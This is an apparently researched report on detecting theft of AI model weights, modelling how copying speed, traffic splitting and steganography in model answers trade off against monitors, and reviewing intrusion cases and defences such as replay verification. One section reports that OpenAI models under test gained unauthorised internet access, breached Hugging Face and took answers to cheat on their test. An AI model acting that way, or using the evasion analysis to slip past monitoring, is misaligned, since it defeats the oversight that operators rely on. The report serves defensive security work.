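The background part always grows as the thief slows down. The traffic part shrinks only if b is greater than 1, so slowing down can lower the chance of discovery only in that case.

The realistic value of b depends on the kind of monitoring. If the defender inspects a random sample of all outgoing data, every gigabyte carries the same risk at any speed, and b is 1. If the alarm responds to any contact with an unfamiliar address, volume hardly matters and b is close to 0, so a thief who slows down only adds days on which the alarm could go off. If the alarm responds to volume, b is above 1, because ordinary variation in traffic hides a small excess but not a large one.

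When b is greater than 1, setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the speed with the lowest risk:

best speed = (h₀ ÷ (k × (b − 1)))^(1/b)

The table shows an invented example with a 2,000 GB model, a background rate of 0.002 (0.2 percent a day), k = 0.00002 and b = 2.

| Copied per day | Days needed | Background part | Traffic part | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 20 | 0.04 | 4.00 | 98 percent |
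| 50 GB | 40 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 88 percent |
| 20 GB | 100 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 63 percent |
| 10 GB | 200 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 55 percent |
| 5 GB | 400 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 63 percent |
| 2 GB | 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.08 | 88 percent |

Slowing the copying from 100 GB to 10 GB a day cuts the chance of discovery from 98 to 55 percent. Slowing it further to 2 GB a day raises the chance to 88 percent, even though the traffic itself is almost undetectable at that rate.

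If the defender doubles the background rate, for example through more frequent inspections, the lowest chance of discovery rises from 55 to 68 percent. Doubling k, the sensitivity of the traffic monitoring, has the same effect. The thief's best response to more inspections is to copy faster, at 14 GB a day for 141 days, while the best response to better traffic monitoring is to slow down to 7 GB a day for 283 days. A developer that replaces its models often would therefore gain more from better monitoring, since it may replace the model before the thief finishes copying it.

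With b at 2, the best copying speed is the same for models of every size, but the total risk at that speed grows in proportion to the model's size. The lowest possible chance of discovery is 33 percent for a 1 TB model and 80 percent for a 4 TB model.

The background rate of discovery also applies to a thief who copies too slowly to set off the traffic monitor. In the earlier example of matching traffic to requests, the alarm for one group of servers went off at 1 GB of unexplained data a day. A thief who stayed just below that level would need 2,000 days to copy the weights. At a background rate of 0.2 percent a day, the chance of discovery in that time would be 98 percent.

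Splitting the copy across machines makes it faster but does not necessarily lower the chance of discovery. Suppose ten machines each leak 10 GB a day, the operator monitors each one separately, and each has its own background rate of 0.2 percent. The copy then takes 20 days instead of 200, but it uses the same number of machine-days, so the chance of discovery is still 55 percent. If the operator also monitored the combined traffic, the chance would be higher, because 100 GB a day now leaves the site.

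Nobody has published measurements of h₀, k or b for thefts of model weights, so the percentages only illustrate how the trade-off works. There is a statistical reason, though, to expect the exponent to be near 2.

### Adding up evidence over many days

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War as a way to add up evidence. Applied to outbound traffic, it compares the possibility that nobody is stealing anything with the possibility that a thief is taking d gigabytes a day. For each day's reading, the monitor calculates how many times more likely the reading is with such a theft than without one. It multiplies these ratios together and raises the alarm when the product reaches 1/a. If a is 0.001, the product has to reach 1,000, and the chance that it ever does so when there is no theft is at most 0.1 percent.

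Suppose that unexplained traffic follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of s gigabytes a day. A steady theft then adds d² ÷ (2s²) to the logarithm of the product on an average day, and the alarm needs a total of ln(1/a). Dividing one by the other gives the delay:

days until the alarm ≈ 2s² × ln(1/a) ÷ d²

A thief who halves the daily amount therefore quadruples the time to the alarm. This matches an exponent of 2 in the model above, where halving the speed cuts the traffic part of the daily rate to a quarter.

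To copy M gigabytes in T days, the thief has to take M ÷ T a day. Putting this into the formula gives the shortest copy that, on average, finishes before the alarm:

shortest copy in days ≈ M² ÷ (2s² × ln(1/a))

The next table uses an invented standard deviation of 50 GB a day and a = 0.001.

| Model size | Shortest copy | Copied per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 TB | 7 days | 69 GB |
| 2 TB | 116 days | 17 GB |
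| 4 TB | 463 days | 8.6 GB |

A model eight times as large takes 64 times as long to copy, because there is eight times as much data and the thief must copy it at one-eighth the speed.

In this example, a thief who takes exactly 116 days still has about a 60 percent chance of setting off the alarm before the copy is complete, because the readings vary by chance. Doubling the time to 232 days lowers this to 13 percent, and tripling it to 347 days lowers it to 2.5 percent. Halving it to 58 days raises it to 95 percent. These figures cover only the traffic monitor, and the background risk grows with every extra day.

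The other input that matters a great deal is the standard deviation, which measures how well the operator can predict ordinary traffic. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) studies the same issue in radio, where a sender hides a weak signal beneath a public one. The listener knows as much as possible about the public signal and subtracts an estimate of it before looking for the hidden one. The amount the sender can hide depends on what remains after the subtraction, which is the noise in the listener's receiver plus the error in the estimate. The strength of the public signal matters only if it makes that error larger.

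In a datacentre, the traffic that the operator can account for is the equivalent of the public signal. The table applies the formula to a 2 TB copy, using the earlier invented examples of 100 servers or server groups.

| What the operator monitors | Standard deviation per day | Shortest copy of 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Total traffic, including shared swings in demand | 108 GB | 25 days |
| Total traffic after removing those swings | 40 GB | 181 days |
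| Traffic left after matching it to the request log | 3 GB | 88 years |

The last row assumes that the matching errors are independent across groups and days and average out to zero. Even a small constant error would make that row's result wrong.

### Monitors that run all the time

Wald's test starts at a known moment, but an operator doesn't know when a theft will begin. If the running total continued for years without a theft, it would build up strong evidence against one, and the evidence from a real theft would first have to cancel all of that. The British statistician E. S. Page solved this with the cumulative sum procedure, or CuSum, which resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero.

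*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) summarises the classical results. For a given average time between false alarms, CuSum has the shortest possible average delay in the worst case. When false alarms are very rare, the delay is close to the logarithm of the average time between them, divided by the average evidence per day. This is the earlier formula with the number of days between false alarms in place of 1/a.

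That approximation assumes a theft of fixed size. A thief who knows how the operator has set the monitor may take so little each day that the approximation fails. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, worked out this case from two exact formulas. If h is the alarm threshold, then:

average days between false alarms = (2s² ÷ d²) × (e^h − h − 1)

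average days until a theft sets off the alarm = (2s² ÷ d²) × (e^(−h) + h − 1)

The operator chooses h to get an acceptable false alarm rate from the first formula, then calculates the delay with the second. The table assumes one false alarm every 1,000 days and, again, a standard deviation of 50 GB.

| Copied per day | Delay by the approximation | Exact average delay | Stolen by then | Days needed for 2 TB |
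|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB | 14 days | 10 days | 520 GB | 40 |
| 20 GB | 86 days | 43 days | 860 GB | 100 |
| 10 GB | 345 days | 111 days | 1,110 GB | 200 |
| 5 GB | 1,382 days | 243 days | 1,210 GB | 400 |
| 2 GB | 8,635 days | 497 days | 990 GB | 1,000 |

At every speed in the table, the alarm comes on average well before the 2 TB copy is complete. The thief gets the most data, about 1.2 TB, by copying roughly 5 GB a day. Slower copying yields less, because even a monitor that could not detect the theft would raise a false alarm every 1,000 days.

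This looks much better for the defender than the 116 days in Wald's test, but it comes with more false alarms. Wald's test allowed a 0.1 percent chance of ever raising one. A monitor that raises one every 1,000 days on average has about an 11 percent chance of doing so in any 116 days. It can therefore raise an alarm on weaker evidence, about 65 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1 for a theft of 17 GB a day.

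The benefit also depends on how staff respond to an alarm. At 2 GB a day, an alarm is due more to chance than to the theft, and an analyst who looks only at that day's traffic will find nothing unusual. The alarm is useful only if it leads to a check that doesn't depend on volume, such as comparing the programs on the servers with an approved list.

Ramtin and colleagues found that the most data a thief can expect to take before triggering an alarm grows with the square root of the time between false alarms. An operator who accepts one false alarm every 250 days instead of every 1,000 halves the peak in this example to about 600 GB. One every 100 days lowers it to about 380 GB. Three or four false alarms a year are a small burden for a single monitor on a site's total traffic, but an operator with thousands of separate monitors couldn't handle that rate on each.

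These calculations assume that the operator has tuned the monitor to the thief's speed. In practice, an operator would run several monitors, each tuned to a different speed, and accept a few more false alarms. Another option is an e-process, a running score of evidence that remains valid however long the monitor runs.

*LPD Communication* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies the problem from the sender's side. The sender succeeds by finishing before the alarm, and chooses the strength and length of the transmission to get the most data out. The paper compares CuSum with a Shewhart test, which looks at each reading on its own, and with a third method that, like CuSum, accumulates evidence. This sender can stop at any point and keep whatever has arrived, but a thief copying weights has less freedom because part of a model may be worth little.

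### The square-root law

The largest theft that stays below the alarm threshold grows with the square root of the time available, as rearranging the formula for the shortest copying time shows. In the example with a standard deviation of 50 GB, a thief can copy 2 TB in 116 days without triggering the alarm, but needs four times as long to copy 4 TB.

The same pattern appears in several fields. Ker found it for data hidden in batches of photographs. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves it for a sender who hides a radio signal in background noise. Over n uses of the channel, the sender can hide a number of bits proportional to the square root of n. If the sender exceeds that limit, then as n grows, either the listener almost certainly detects the signal or the intended receiver can't decode it reliably.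 A signal counts as hidden if the listener's chances of a false alarm and of a miss add up to nearly 1, meaning the listener does little better than guessing.

As with pooled traffic, the reason is that random variation in a total grows only with the square root of the number of readings. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) point out in *Hiding Information in Noise* that a listener who simply measures total power will notice a sender who adds more power than this variation. The share of the channel that the sender can use without being noticed therefore shrinks as the number of readings grows.

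*Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to computer networks. If ordinary traffic consists of N packets, a sender can add a number of packets proportional to √N without detection. A monitor that only counts packets will detect larger additions with high probability.

At 80 GB a day, the earlier example site sends about 3.2 billion packets of 1,500 bytes in 60 days. Suppose the packets leave at random, independent moments, and the thief wants the monitor's two error rates to add up to at least 90 percent. By the paper's method, the thief can then send only about 8,000 extra packets, or 12 MB. Real traffic comes in bursts and varies far more than in this example, so a real thief could hide more. The limit grows with the square root of time, but its size also depends on how unpredictable the traffic is.

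An intruder also uses computing time to read, package and send the weights. *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (2026) considers extra jobs hidden among a server's legitimate work and also finds a square-root limit. In its analysis, the number of jobs a server completes in one busy period is at least as informative as the length of that period. This favours counting jobs if an operator can log only one of the two, although the analysis covers a single queue with a simple random pattern of extra jobs.

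### When the baseline is wrong

All these limits assume that the operator knows what normal traffic looks like. If the operator doesn't, the square-root law can fail. Huang and colleagues list several conditions from earlier work under which a sender may be able to hide data at a steady rate indefinitely, including uncertainty about the strength of the background noise. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude lasting uncertainty of this kind from their proof.

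The baseline may drift for innocent reasons. If the site that sends 80 GB a day gains customers and its traffic grows by 1 percent a week, it will send 11 GB a day more after three months, compared with the 17 GB a day that the thief took in the earlier example. A monitor with a fixed baseline would soon raise an alarm over the growth alone, and an operator who raises the baseline by hand each time could hide a theft. Predicting the traffic from the number of requests avoids most of this problem, because genuine growth brings more requests.

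The formulas also treat each day's variation as independent, but successive days may resemble each other, as when a busy Tuesday follows a busy Monday. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5 and halves with each further day of separation, the variance of a long total is three times what the formula assumes. The shortest copying time for 2 TB then falls from 116 days to 39.

Extreme days also loosen the square-root limit. With the error-prone detector in Ker's main experiment, the amount a sender can hide from a monitor that uses averages grows as the number of pictures raised to the power of 0.62, instead of 0.5. If server traffic behaved like this, a thief who took four times as long could copy 2.4 times as much, instead of twice as much.

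A more serious problem is a baseline that already includes the theft. If an intruder is taking 17 GB a day while the operator measures normal traffic, the baseline will be 17 GB too high, and a theft at that speed will never show up as an excess. A baseline that follows the average of the last 30 days can also hide a theft, even if it starts out clean, because after 30 days a steady theft has become part of the average. Even if all 17 GB a day had counted as unexplained during those 30 days, it would have supplied only a quarter of the evidence that Wald's test needs.

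An operator can reduce this risk by keeping an old baseline for comparison and measuring a new one on freshly installed servers. Matching traffic to a request log that the intruder can't alter is even safer.

Not knowing when the copying started weakens detection much less. *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) analyses a sender who secretly picks one of many possible time slots. The amount the sender can hide then grows in proportion to √(n log T), where T is the number of slots. Raising the number of slots from 10 to 1,000 increases this limit by a factor of only about 1.7.

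### Shortening the time a thief can use

A slow copy is worth making only if the model is still valuable when the copy is finished. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests that leaks over months or years may be economically irrelevant, but it doesn't estimate how fast a stolen model loses value. The rate probably depends on what the thief wants. A company that wants to sell a competing service needs a current model, but someone who wants to remove the safeguards and use the model for attacks may be content with an old one, as long as it is better than anything available for download.

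A thief with a deadline must copy at some minimum speed. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which the background rate was 0.2 percent a day and the safest speed was 10 GB a day for 200 days. It assumes that a copy is worthless once the developer has replaced the model.

| Time until replacement | Minimum speed for 2 TB | Lowest chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 200 days or more | 10 GB a day | 55 percent |
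| 90 days | 22 GB a day | 66 percent |
| 60 days | 33 GB a day | 77 percent |
| 30 days | 67 GB a day | 93 percent |

Replacing a frontier model every month isn't realistic, and a minor update may leave an old copy almost as useful as before. The time available for copying also depends on when the thief starts. An intruder who takes half of the model's commercial life to reach the weights must copy them at least twice as fast as one who starts on the day of release. Defences that delay the break-in therefore make the copying easier to detect.

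The defender can also interrupt the copy by changing credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and permissions that give access to the weights. An intruder whose stolen login expires has to steal another or find a different way in, and each attempt gives the defender another chance to detect them. If credentials change every 30 days and each re-entry has a 5 percent chance of exposing the intruder, this adds an average of 0.17 percent a day to the background rate, nearly doubling it. The lowest chance of discovery would then rise from 55 to 66 percent. With weekly changes, it would be 82 percent.

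Regularly reinstalling the servers from a trusted copy of the software works similarly, because it removes programs the intruder has left behind. Both measures are most effective against slow copies. A thief who finishes in ten days may never encounter a monthly change, while one who needs 200 days has to get through six. The calculation assumes that every change locks the intruder out. But someone who controls the system that issues new credentials, or the stored software used to reinstall the servers, keeps access after each change without breaking in again.

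## How long do real intruders stay unnoticed?

Intruders typically go unnoticed for about two weeks in the cases that the security company Mandiant investigates. Spies stay unnoticed for months, and in one recent campaign they did so for more than a year on average. An intruder copying a large model slowly could often finish in that time. But spies mostly take emails, documents and code, so their cases are a poor guide to how soon an operator would notice terabytes of data leaving.

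Nobody has directly measured how long intruders who steal model weights stay unnoticed. As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights from a datacentre.

### Dwell times in recent investigations

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's first entry and discovery. The most widely quoted figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that organisations call in after a break-in. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of work on targeted attacks during 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

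Intruders stayed unnoticed for a median of 122 days in espionage cases, and for the same time in cases of North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. These cases are closer to a theft of weights because they involve foreign spies and insiders. Mandiant attributes most of the rise in the overall median to these cases. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the groups it observed, twice the share of the year before, so defenders may not have become slower. In the same year, the share of organisations that found the first evidence themselves, without hearing from an outsider or the attacker, rose from 43 to 52 percent.

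The longest recent average time undetected is 393 days, from a campaign named after BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets an intruder return to a network at will. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) reported the figure in *Another BRICKSTORM* and suspect the intruders of links to China. The victims were American organisations, most notably law firms, technology companies and providers of online software and outsourced services. Mandiant's 2026 report repeats the figure, and Kutscher (2026) rounds it to nearly 400 days in *M-Trends 2026*. All three publications come from Google, so the later two do not independently confirm the first.

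A dwell time can be converted to a daily discovery rate, p, if the chance of discovery is the same every day:

from a median: p = 1 − 0.5^(1 ÷ median days)

from a mean: p = 1 ÷ mean days

The table also gives the chance of staying unnoticed for three periods used earlier: the 23 days it takes to copy 2 TB at 1 MB/s, the limit of about 60 days from Dean's forecast, and the 118 days the copy takes in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

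| Cases | Dwell time | Daily discovery rate | Unnoticed for 23 days | For 60 days | For 118 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Mandiant cases, 2025 | 14 days (median) | 4.8 percent | 32 percent | 5 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Espionage, 2025 | 122 days (median) | 0.57 percent | 88 percent | 71 percent | 51 percent |
| BRICKSTORM | 393 days (mean) | 0.25 percent | 94 percent | 86 percent | 74 percent |

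The BRICKSTORM figure is a mean, which a few very long intrusions can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with the two medians. If the chance of discovery were a constant 0.25 percent a day, the BRICKSTORM median would be 272 days.

*Aggressive Compression* assumed a daily rate of 0.1 percent, which implies an average dwell time about two and a half times that of the BRICKSTORM intruders. The assumption therefore looks too favourable to the thief, even before allowing for the 30 GB a day that has to leave the service unnoticed.

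An intruder can also be discovered before the copying starts. If a spy needs 30 days to find the files and then 60 days to copy them, the chance of staying unnoticed for all 90 days is 60 percent at the espionage rate, compared with 71 percent for the copying alone.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The statistics include only intrusions that someone has found, so the longest ones may be missing. CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reported dozens of victims and attacks going back at least three years, counting only cases uncovered in the previous four months. Officials had limited visibility. If many intrusions are still running, the true average is higher than 393 days.

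Start dates are uncertain too. Yoder and colleagues found that in many BRICKSTORM cases the victim had already deleted the logs from the time of the break-in. Investigators then have to date the break-in from the earliest surviving trace, which probably makes some intrusions look shorter than they were. Kutscher warns that the usual 90 days of logs are far too few for intrusions this long.

Ransomware pushes the overall median down because its operators, after encrypting or stealing data, have to announce themselves to demand payment. The attacker informed the victim in 44 percent of the ransomware cases that Mandiant handled and in 14 percent of all its cases. Someone who wants to use stolen weights quietly has no reason to announce the theft. On the other hand, companies don't hire outside investigators for minor break-ins that their own staff clear up within hours, and leaving out these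 short cases pushes the median up.

A constant daily chance of discovery is a rough assumption. As an invented example, suppose that half of all intruders are careless and face a 10 percent chance of discovery each day, while the other half are careful and face 0.5 percent. The median dwell time is then 22 days, and 30 percent of intruders last 100 days, nearly all of them careful ones. A constant rate with the same median, 3.1 percent a day, would predict that only 4 percent last that long. Deriving a single rate from the 14-day median probably also understates the chance that a long copy goes unnoticed, since the cases behind that median range from noisy extortion to patient espionage.

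Discoveries can also come in groups. Once investigators publish a description of a hidden program, every other victim can search for it. Google released a scanner for BRICKSTORM with its 2025 findings. An intruder who reuses the same program at many companies may face very little risk of discovery for a year, then a high risk in the week after publication. A thief who builds new tools for a single AI company would avoid this danger.

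The most important difference between these intrusions and the theft of weights is the amount of data. The BRICKSTORM intruders mainly wanted the emails of particular people, and in several cases also downloaded source code. These files can be large, but few victims would have lost close to 2 TB this way. The espionage rates are therefore best read as estimates of the background rate in the previous section. If traffic monitoring stayed the same, the BRICKSTORM rate would raise the thief's lowest possible chance of discovery in that section's invented example from 55 to 59 percent, and the espionage median would raise it to 74 percent.

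These intruders preferred to stay on network appliances, such as firewalls and remote-access equipment, which often can't run security software and which many companies leave out of their central logs. A meter at the datacentre's outer boundary would still count the outgoing bytes. Yoder and colleagues also point out that an appliance's management address should rarely contact anything on the internet except the manufacturer.

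Finding an intruder doesn't always stop the theft. In several cases, someone had already removed the BRICKSTORM program from the victim's machines, and investigators found it only in old backups. Such a discovery comes too late for a company that has lost its weights. In another case, the intruders installed a new copy after the victim had begun its investigation.

### The Tianjin supercomputing centre

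One alleged theft involved far more data than the weights of any AI model. In February 2026 an anonymous seller advertised more than 10 petabytes (10,000 TB) said to come from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, China. The state-run centre does large calculations for more than 6,000 clients, including defence organisations. SpyCloud's *February Cybercrime Update* (2026) dates the first sale post to 4 February. Two days later, a Telegram channel called FlamingChina published samples.

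Marc Hofer, a security researcher who writes the blog NetAskari, later contacted someone who claimed to be the hacker. According to NetAskari's *NSCC hack*, this person said that the extraction took about six months and that a large network of machines fetched the data in pieces and stored it. The person also claimed to still have access to the centre and to be able to download damaged pieces again. If so, the centre had not shut the intruder out some seven weeks after the public advertisement.

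Outside experts confirmed much less than this:

| Seller's claim | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| The data came from the Tianjin centre | Several specialists examined samples and found them genuine or consistent with the centre's work |
| The full set exceeds 10 PB | Hofer saw a screenshot of storage holding about that much, which he did not consider proof |
| The extraction took six months | None beyond the seller's account |
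| The intruder still had access in March | None beyond the seller's account |

The samples came to a few gigabytes, less than a millionth of the claimed total. They included technical reports, weapons simulations, screenshots of internal directories and at least one document marked secret. In *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*, Yee quotes Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, as saying the samples were exactly what he would expect from such a centre. CNN, which published the article, could not verify the data's origin or the hacker's account.

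The claimed size is the weakest part of the story. In *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, netaskari points out that a seller has an obvious reason to exaggerate, and suspects that taking so much data would have required inside help. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) cites the malware archivist vx-underground, who had never heard of FlamingChina and estimated that storing 10 PB would cost at least $43,000 a month. The seller claims to have stored the data on the same machines that extracted it, which would answer the objection about cost if true. SpyCloud put the price of the full dataset at about $320, while CNN reported hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Chinese authorities had not commented by 9 April.

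If the claim is accurate, the average speed follows from the size and the time:

10 PB × 8 bits ÷ 182 days ≈ 5 Gbit/s

That is about 55 TB a day. At that rate, a 2 TB model would have taken 53 minutes to steal, and the whole theft was as large as 5,000 such models. Either nobody at the centre was comparing the outbound total with the amount that clients were supposed to receive, or nobody acted on the difference. The traffic may have looked ordinary, since clients of a supercomputing centre regularly download very large results. Under the cap of 80 GB a day in the earlier single-site example, the same theft would have taken more than 340 years.

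The conclusion holds even if the claimed amount is greatly exaggerated. If the intruder took only 1 percent of it over the same six months, that would still be 2 TB every four days. But if the intruder took little more than the published samples, the case provides no evidence about how the centre monitored large transfers.

Cary thought that spreading the data over many receiving servers had made an alarm less likely, because many small transfers attract less attention than one large one. He did not consider the method particularly sophisticated. In an invented example, 1,000 receiving machines share the 55 TB equally. Each gets 55 GB a day, at about 5 Mbit/s, which could look like a client downloading its results. Only monitoring that adds up the traffic to all the machines would show the full 5 Gbit/s.

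### Leaked weights and the Ding case

The weights of at least two notable models have leaked, but neither leak involved a break-in at a datacentre. In February 2023, Meta began giving its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

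Both leaks came to light because the leakers published the files. Monitoring outbound traffic at Meta or Mistral would not have revealed the leaks, because the companies had sent out the copies themselves. According to Mensch, the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can show whose copy it is. A watermark helps only if the developer sees the copy, so a recipient who had passed the files on privately might never have been caught.

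In the best-documented theft from inside a leading AI developer, a Google engineer took documents about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. According to US prosecutors, Linwei Ding began uploading the files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files ran to more than 2,000 pages. At the 3,000 bytes a page assumed earlier, that is 6 MB of text, and 2 TB is over 300,000 times as much.

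Google noticed another upload in December 2023 and questioned Ding, who assured the company that the files were gone. Later that month, Google learned that he had appeared before investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It then searched its older network records and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after the first one. Google could reconstruct the theft only because it still had those records. If it had kept logs for just 90 days, it would have found only the last upload.

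No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. A company may not know about a theft, or may decide not to announce it. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023, and that the company had told its staff but not the public. Some developers have accused competitors of distillation (training a model on another model's answers), but distillation does not require a copy of the weights.

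### Intrusions by OpenAI's own models

In 2026 the intruders in several incidents were AI models under test or in training. The most serious happened in July, while OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it, broke into Hugging Face and took material they could use to cheat on the test.

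The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards.

| System the models entered | Start | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal server for software packages | 26 June | Alert on 27 June | Server taken offline on 5 July |
| The internet, from OpenAI's test environment | 8 July | 19 July | First containment measures on 20 July |
| Hugging Face's production systems | 9 to 11 July | About 13 July | Hugging Face stopped the activity about 13 July |

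OpenAI places the compromise of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, while the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that Hugging Face dates the hacking from 9 July and counted more than 17,600 actions. By either account, Hugging Face noticed within days. OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its models had reached the internet, and by then the activity at Hugging Face had been over for almost a week.

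The June intrusion shows why a single dwell time can be misleading. A monitoring tool raised an alert after one day, but staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities and decided they did not need to stop it. The models kept their access for another eight days, until the server failed under the load and a second alert led to a proper investigation. The dwell time is one day if measured to the first alert and nine if measured to the point when someone understood what was happening, and only the second figure matters when a thief is copying weights.

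Earlier, in late May, a team at OpenAI saw a model in training using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the models eventually gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems.

The volume of data taken seems to have been small. The models downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and gained access to credentials and a limited amount of internal data there. According to an earlier statement by OpenAI (2026), they obtained solutions to the test from Hugging Face's production database. They also used four accounts belonging to other people at four outside services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site. OpenAI's statement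 does not mention stolen weights.

These models were trying to pass a test, so their behaviour may differ from that of a thief who works mainly to stay hidden. They also worked fast. An AI intruder could shorten the weeks that a human takes to get in and find the files, leaving more of the same dwell time for copying, but it could not speed up the outbound link. Sending 2 TB in 11 days requires 182 GB a day, or about 17 Mbit/s. A cap of 80 GB a day would limit the total to 880 GB, less than half of the model.

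## Can a copy be hidden inside a model's ordinary answers?

A thief who controls an inference server can hide parts of the weights in ordinary answers, but a defender who reruns a sample of the requests can make this very slow. In recent tests, the attackers who escaped detection hid at most a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, a service that generates a trillion tokens a day would need about a year and a half to leak 2 TB. Passwords and encryption keys, however, are small enough to leak in a handful of answers.

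### Why answers remain a way out

An operator can cap outbound traffic, block unfamiliar addresses and allow outgoing messages only in reply to requests, but it still has to send customers their answers. A compromised server could hide data in the answers it sends to an accomplice with a customer account. Matching the traffic to the request log would not reveal this.

A model's vocabulary limits how much data its answers can hide. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model used in several of the tests below, chooses each token from 151,936 possibilities, so one token can convey at most about 17 bits. At a trillion tokens a day, the answers could hold 2.1 TB, enough for a complete copy of a 2 TB model in a day. However, answers that used this full capacity would be gibberish, and customers would soon complain.

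### What text filters catch

In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), Adam Karvonen proposed using a small language model to measure the perplexity of all outgoing text, which is how poorly the model predicts that text. Normal prose scores low and weights written as text would probably score high, so the operator can block or investigate anything above a threshold. The check can run after an answer has gone out, so it doesn't slow the service.

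The filter doesn't have to be very accurate. Karvonen calculated that sending out a 2 TB copy would take 2,000 days at 1 GB a day of unfiltered traffic. If the filter flagged 100 MB of text a day and the operator let it all through to avoid blocking honest customers, the same copy would take 20,000 days.

The main weakness of such filters is that data can be hidden in fluent text. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in 2002 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a sender can hide messages so well that no practical test of the text alone can find them. The amount of data that can be hidden depends on how much freedom the model has in choosing its words. The compression experiments described earlier, in which Mistral-7B reduced chatbot answers to between 1.5 and 2.7 bits per token, give a rough estimate. At 2 bits per token, a trillion tokens could hide 250 GB, so a perfect text filter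 would increase the copying time only from one day to eight.

Filters also struggle with honest answers that are unpredictable by nature, such as random numbers or serial codes.

### How replay verification works

Replay verification can do better because the defender knows more than the text. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the server picks one using random numbers, which is why the same question can get different answers. A formula generates these random numbers from a single number, the seed. Anyone who has the model, the request and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have picked.

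The procedure has four steps:

1. The gateway that passes answers to customers logs each request, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and software.
2. A separate, trusted server picks a secret random sample from the log.
3. The trusted server runs each sampled request and answer through its own copy of the model and works out which token the seed prescribes at each position.
4. It scores the differences between the prescribed tokens and the ones in the logged answer, and alerts the security team if they are too large or too frequent.

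In the third step, the trusted server predicts each token from the logged text before it. It doesn't generate a new answer, because one harmless difference near the start could change the rest of the text. The server can also predict all positions at once, which *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts at three to five times the speed of generating an answer.

A small sample of answers is enough to catch crude tampering. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3,200 checks, which have a 96 percent chance of catching a problem that affects one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the service. A thief who filled one answer in a thousand with gibberish, at the full 17 bits per token, would need 941 days to copy 2 TB from a service that writes a trillion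 tokens a day. The thief would face the same 96 percent risk of being caught every time the operator checked another 3,200 answers.

### Why honest reruns also differ

Subtle tampering is harder to find, because even an uncompromised server doesn't always produce the tokens that the replay predicts. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each sum is rounded down to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01.

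A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions. Their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once. In a model built from many experts, the other requests can also affect which experts process a token.

Rounding usually changes the outcome only when two tokens are almost tied. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how far the token in the answer was from winning:

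gap = final score of the prescribed token − final score of the token sent

A token's final score is the model's score for it plus the random amount the seed assigns to it. The gap is zero if the server sent the prescribed token. For example, if the prescribed token has a final score of 7.30, a token that scored 7.29 could easily have had the highest final score on a different chip, but one that scored 4.10 could not.

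Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. This holds even for text that looks random. In an informal test, one of the method's developers gave Llama 3.3 70B a list of 99 random numbers and asked for one more, with random token selection switched off. Ten attempts produced only two different numbers.

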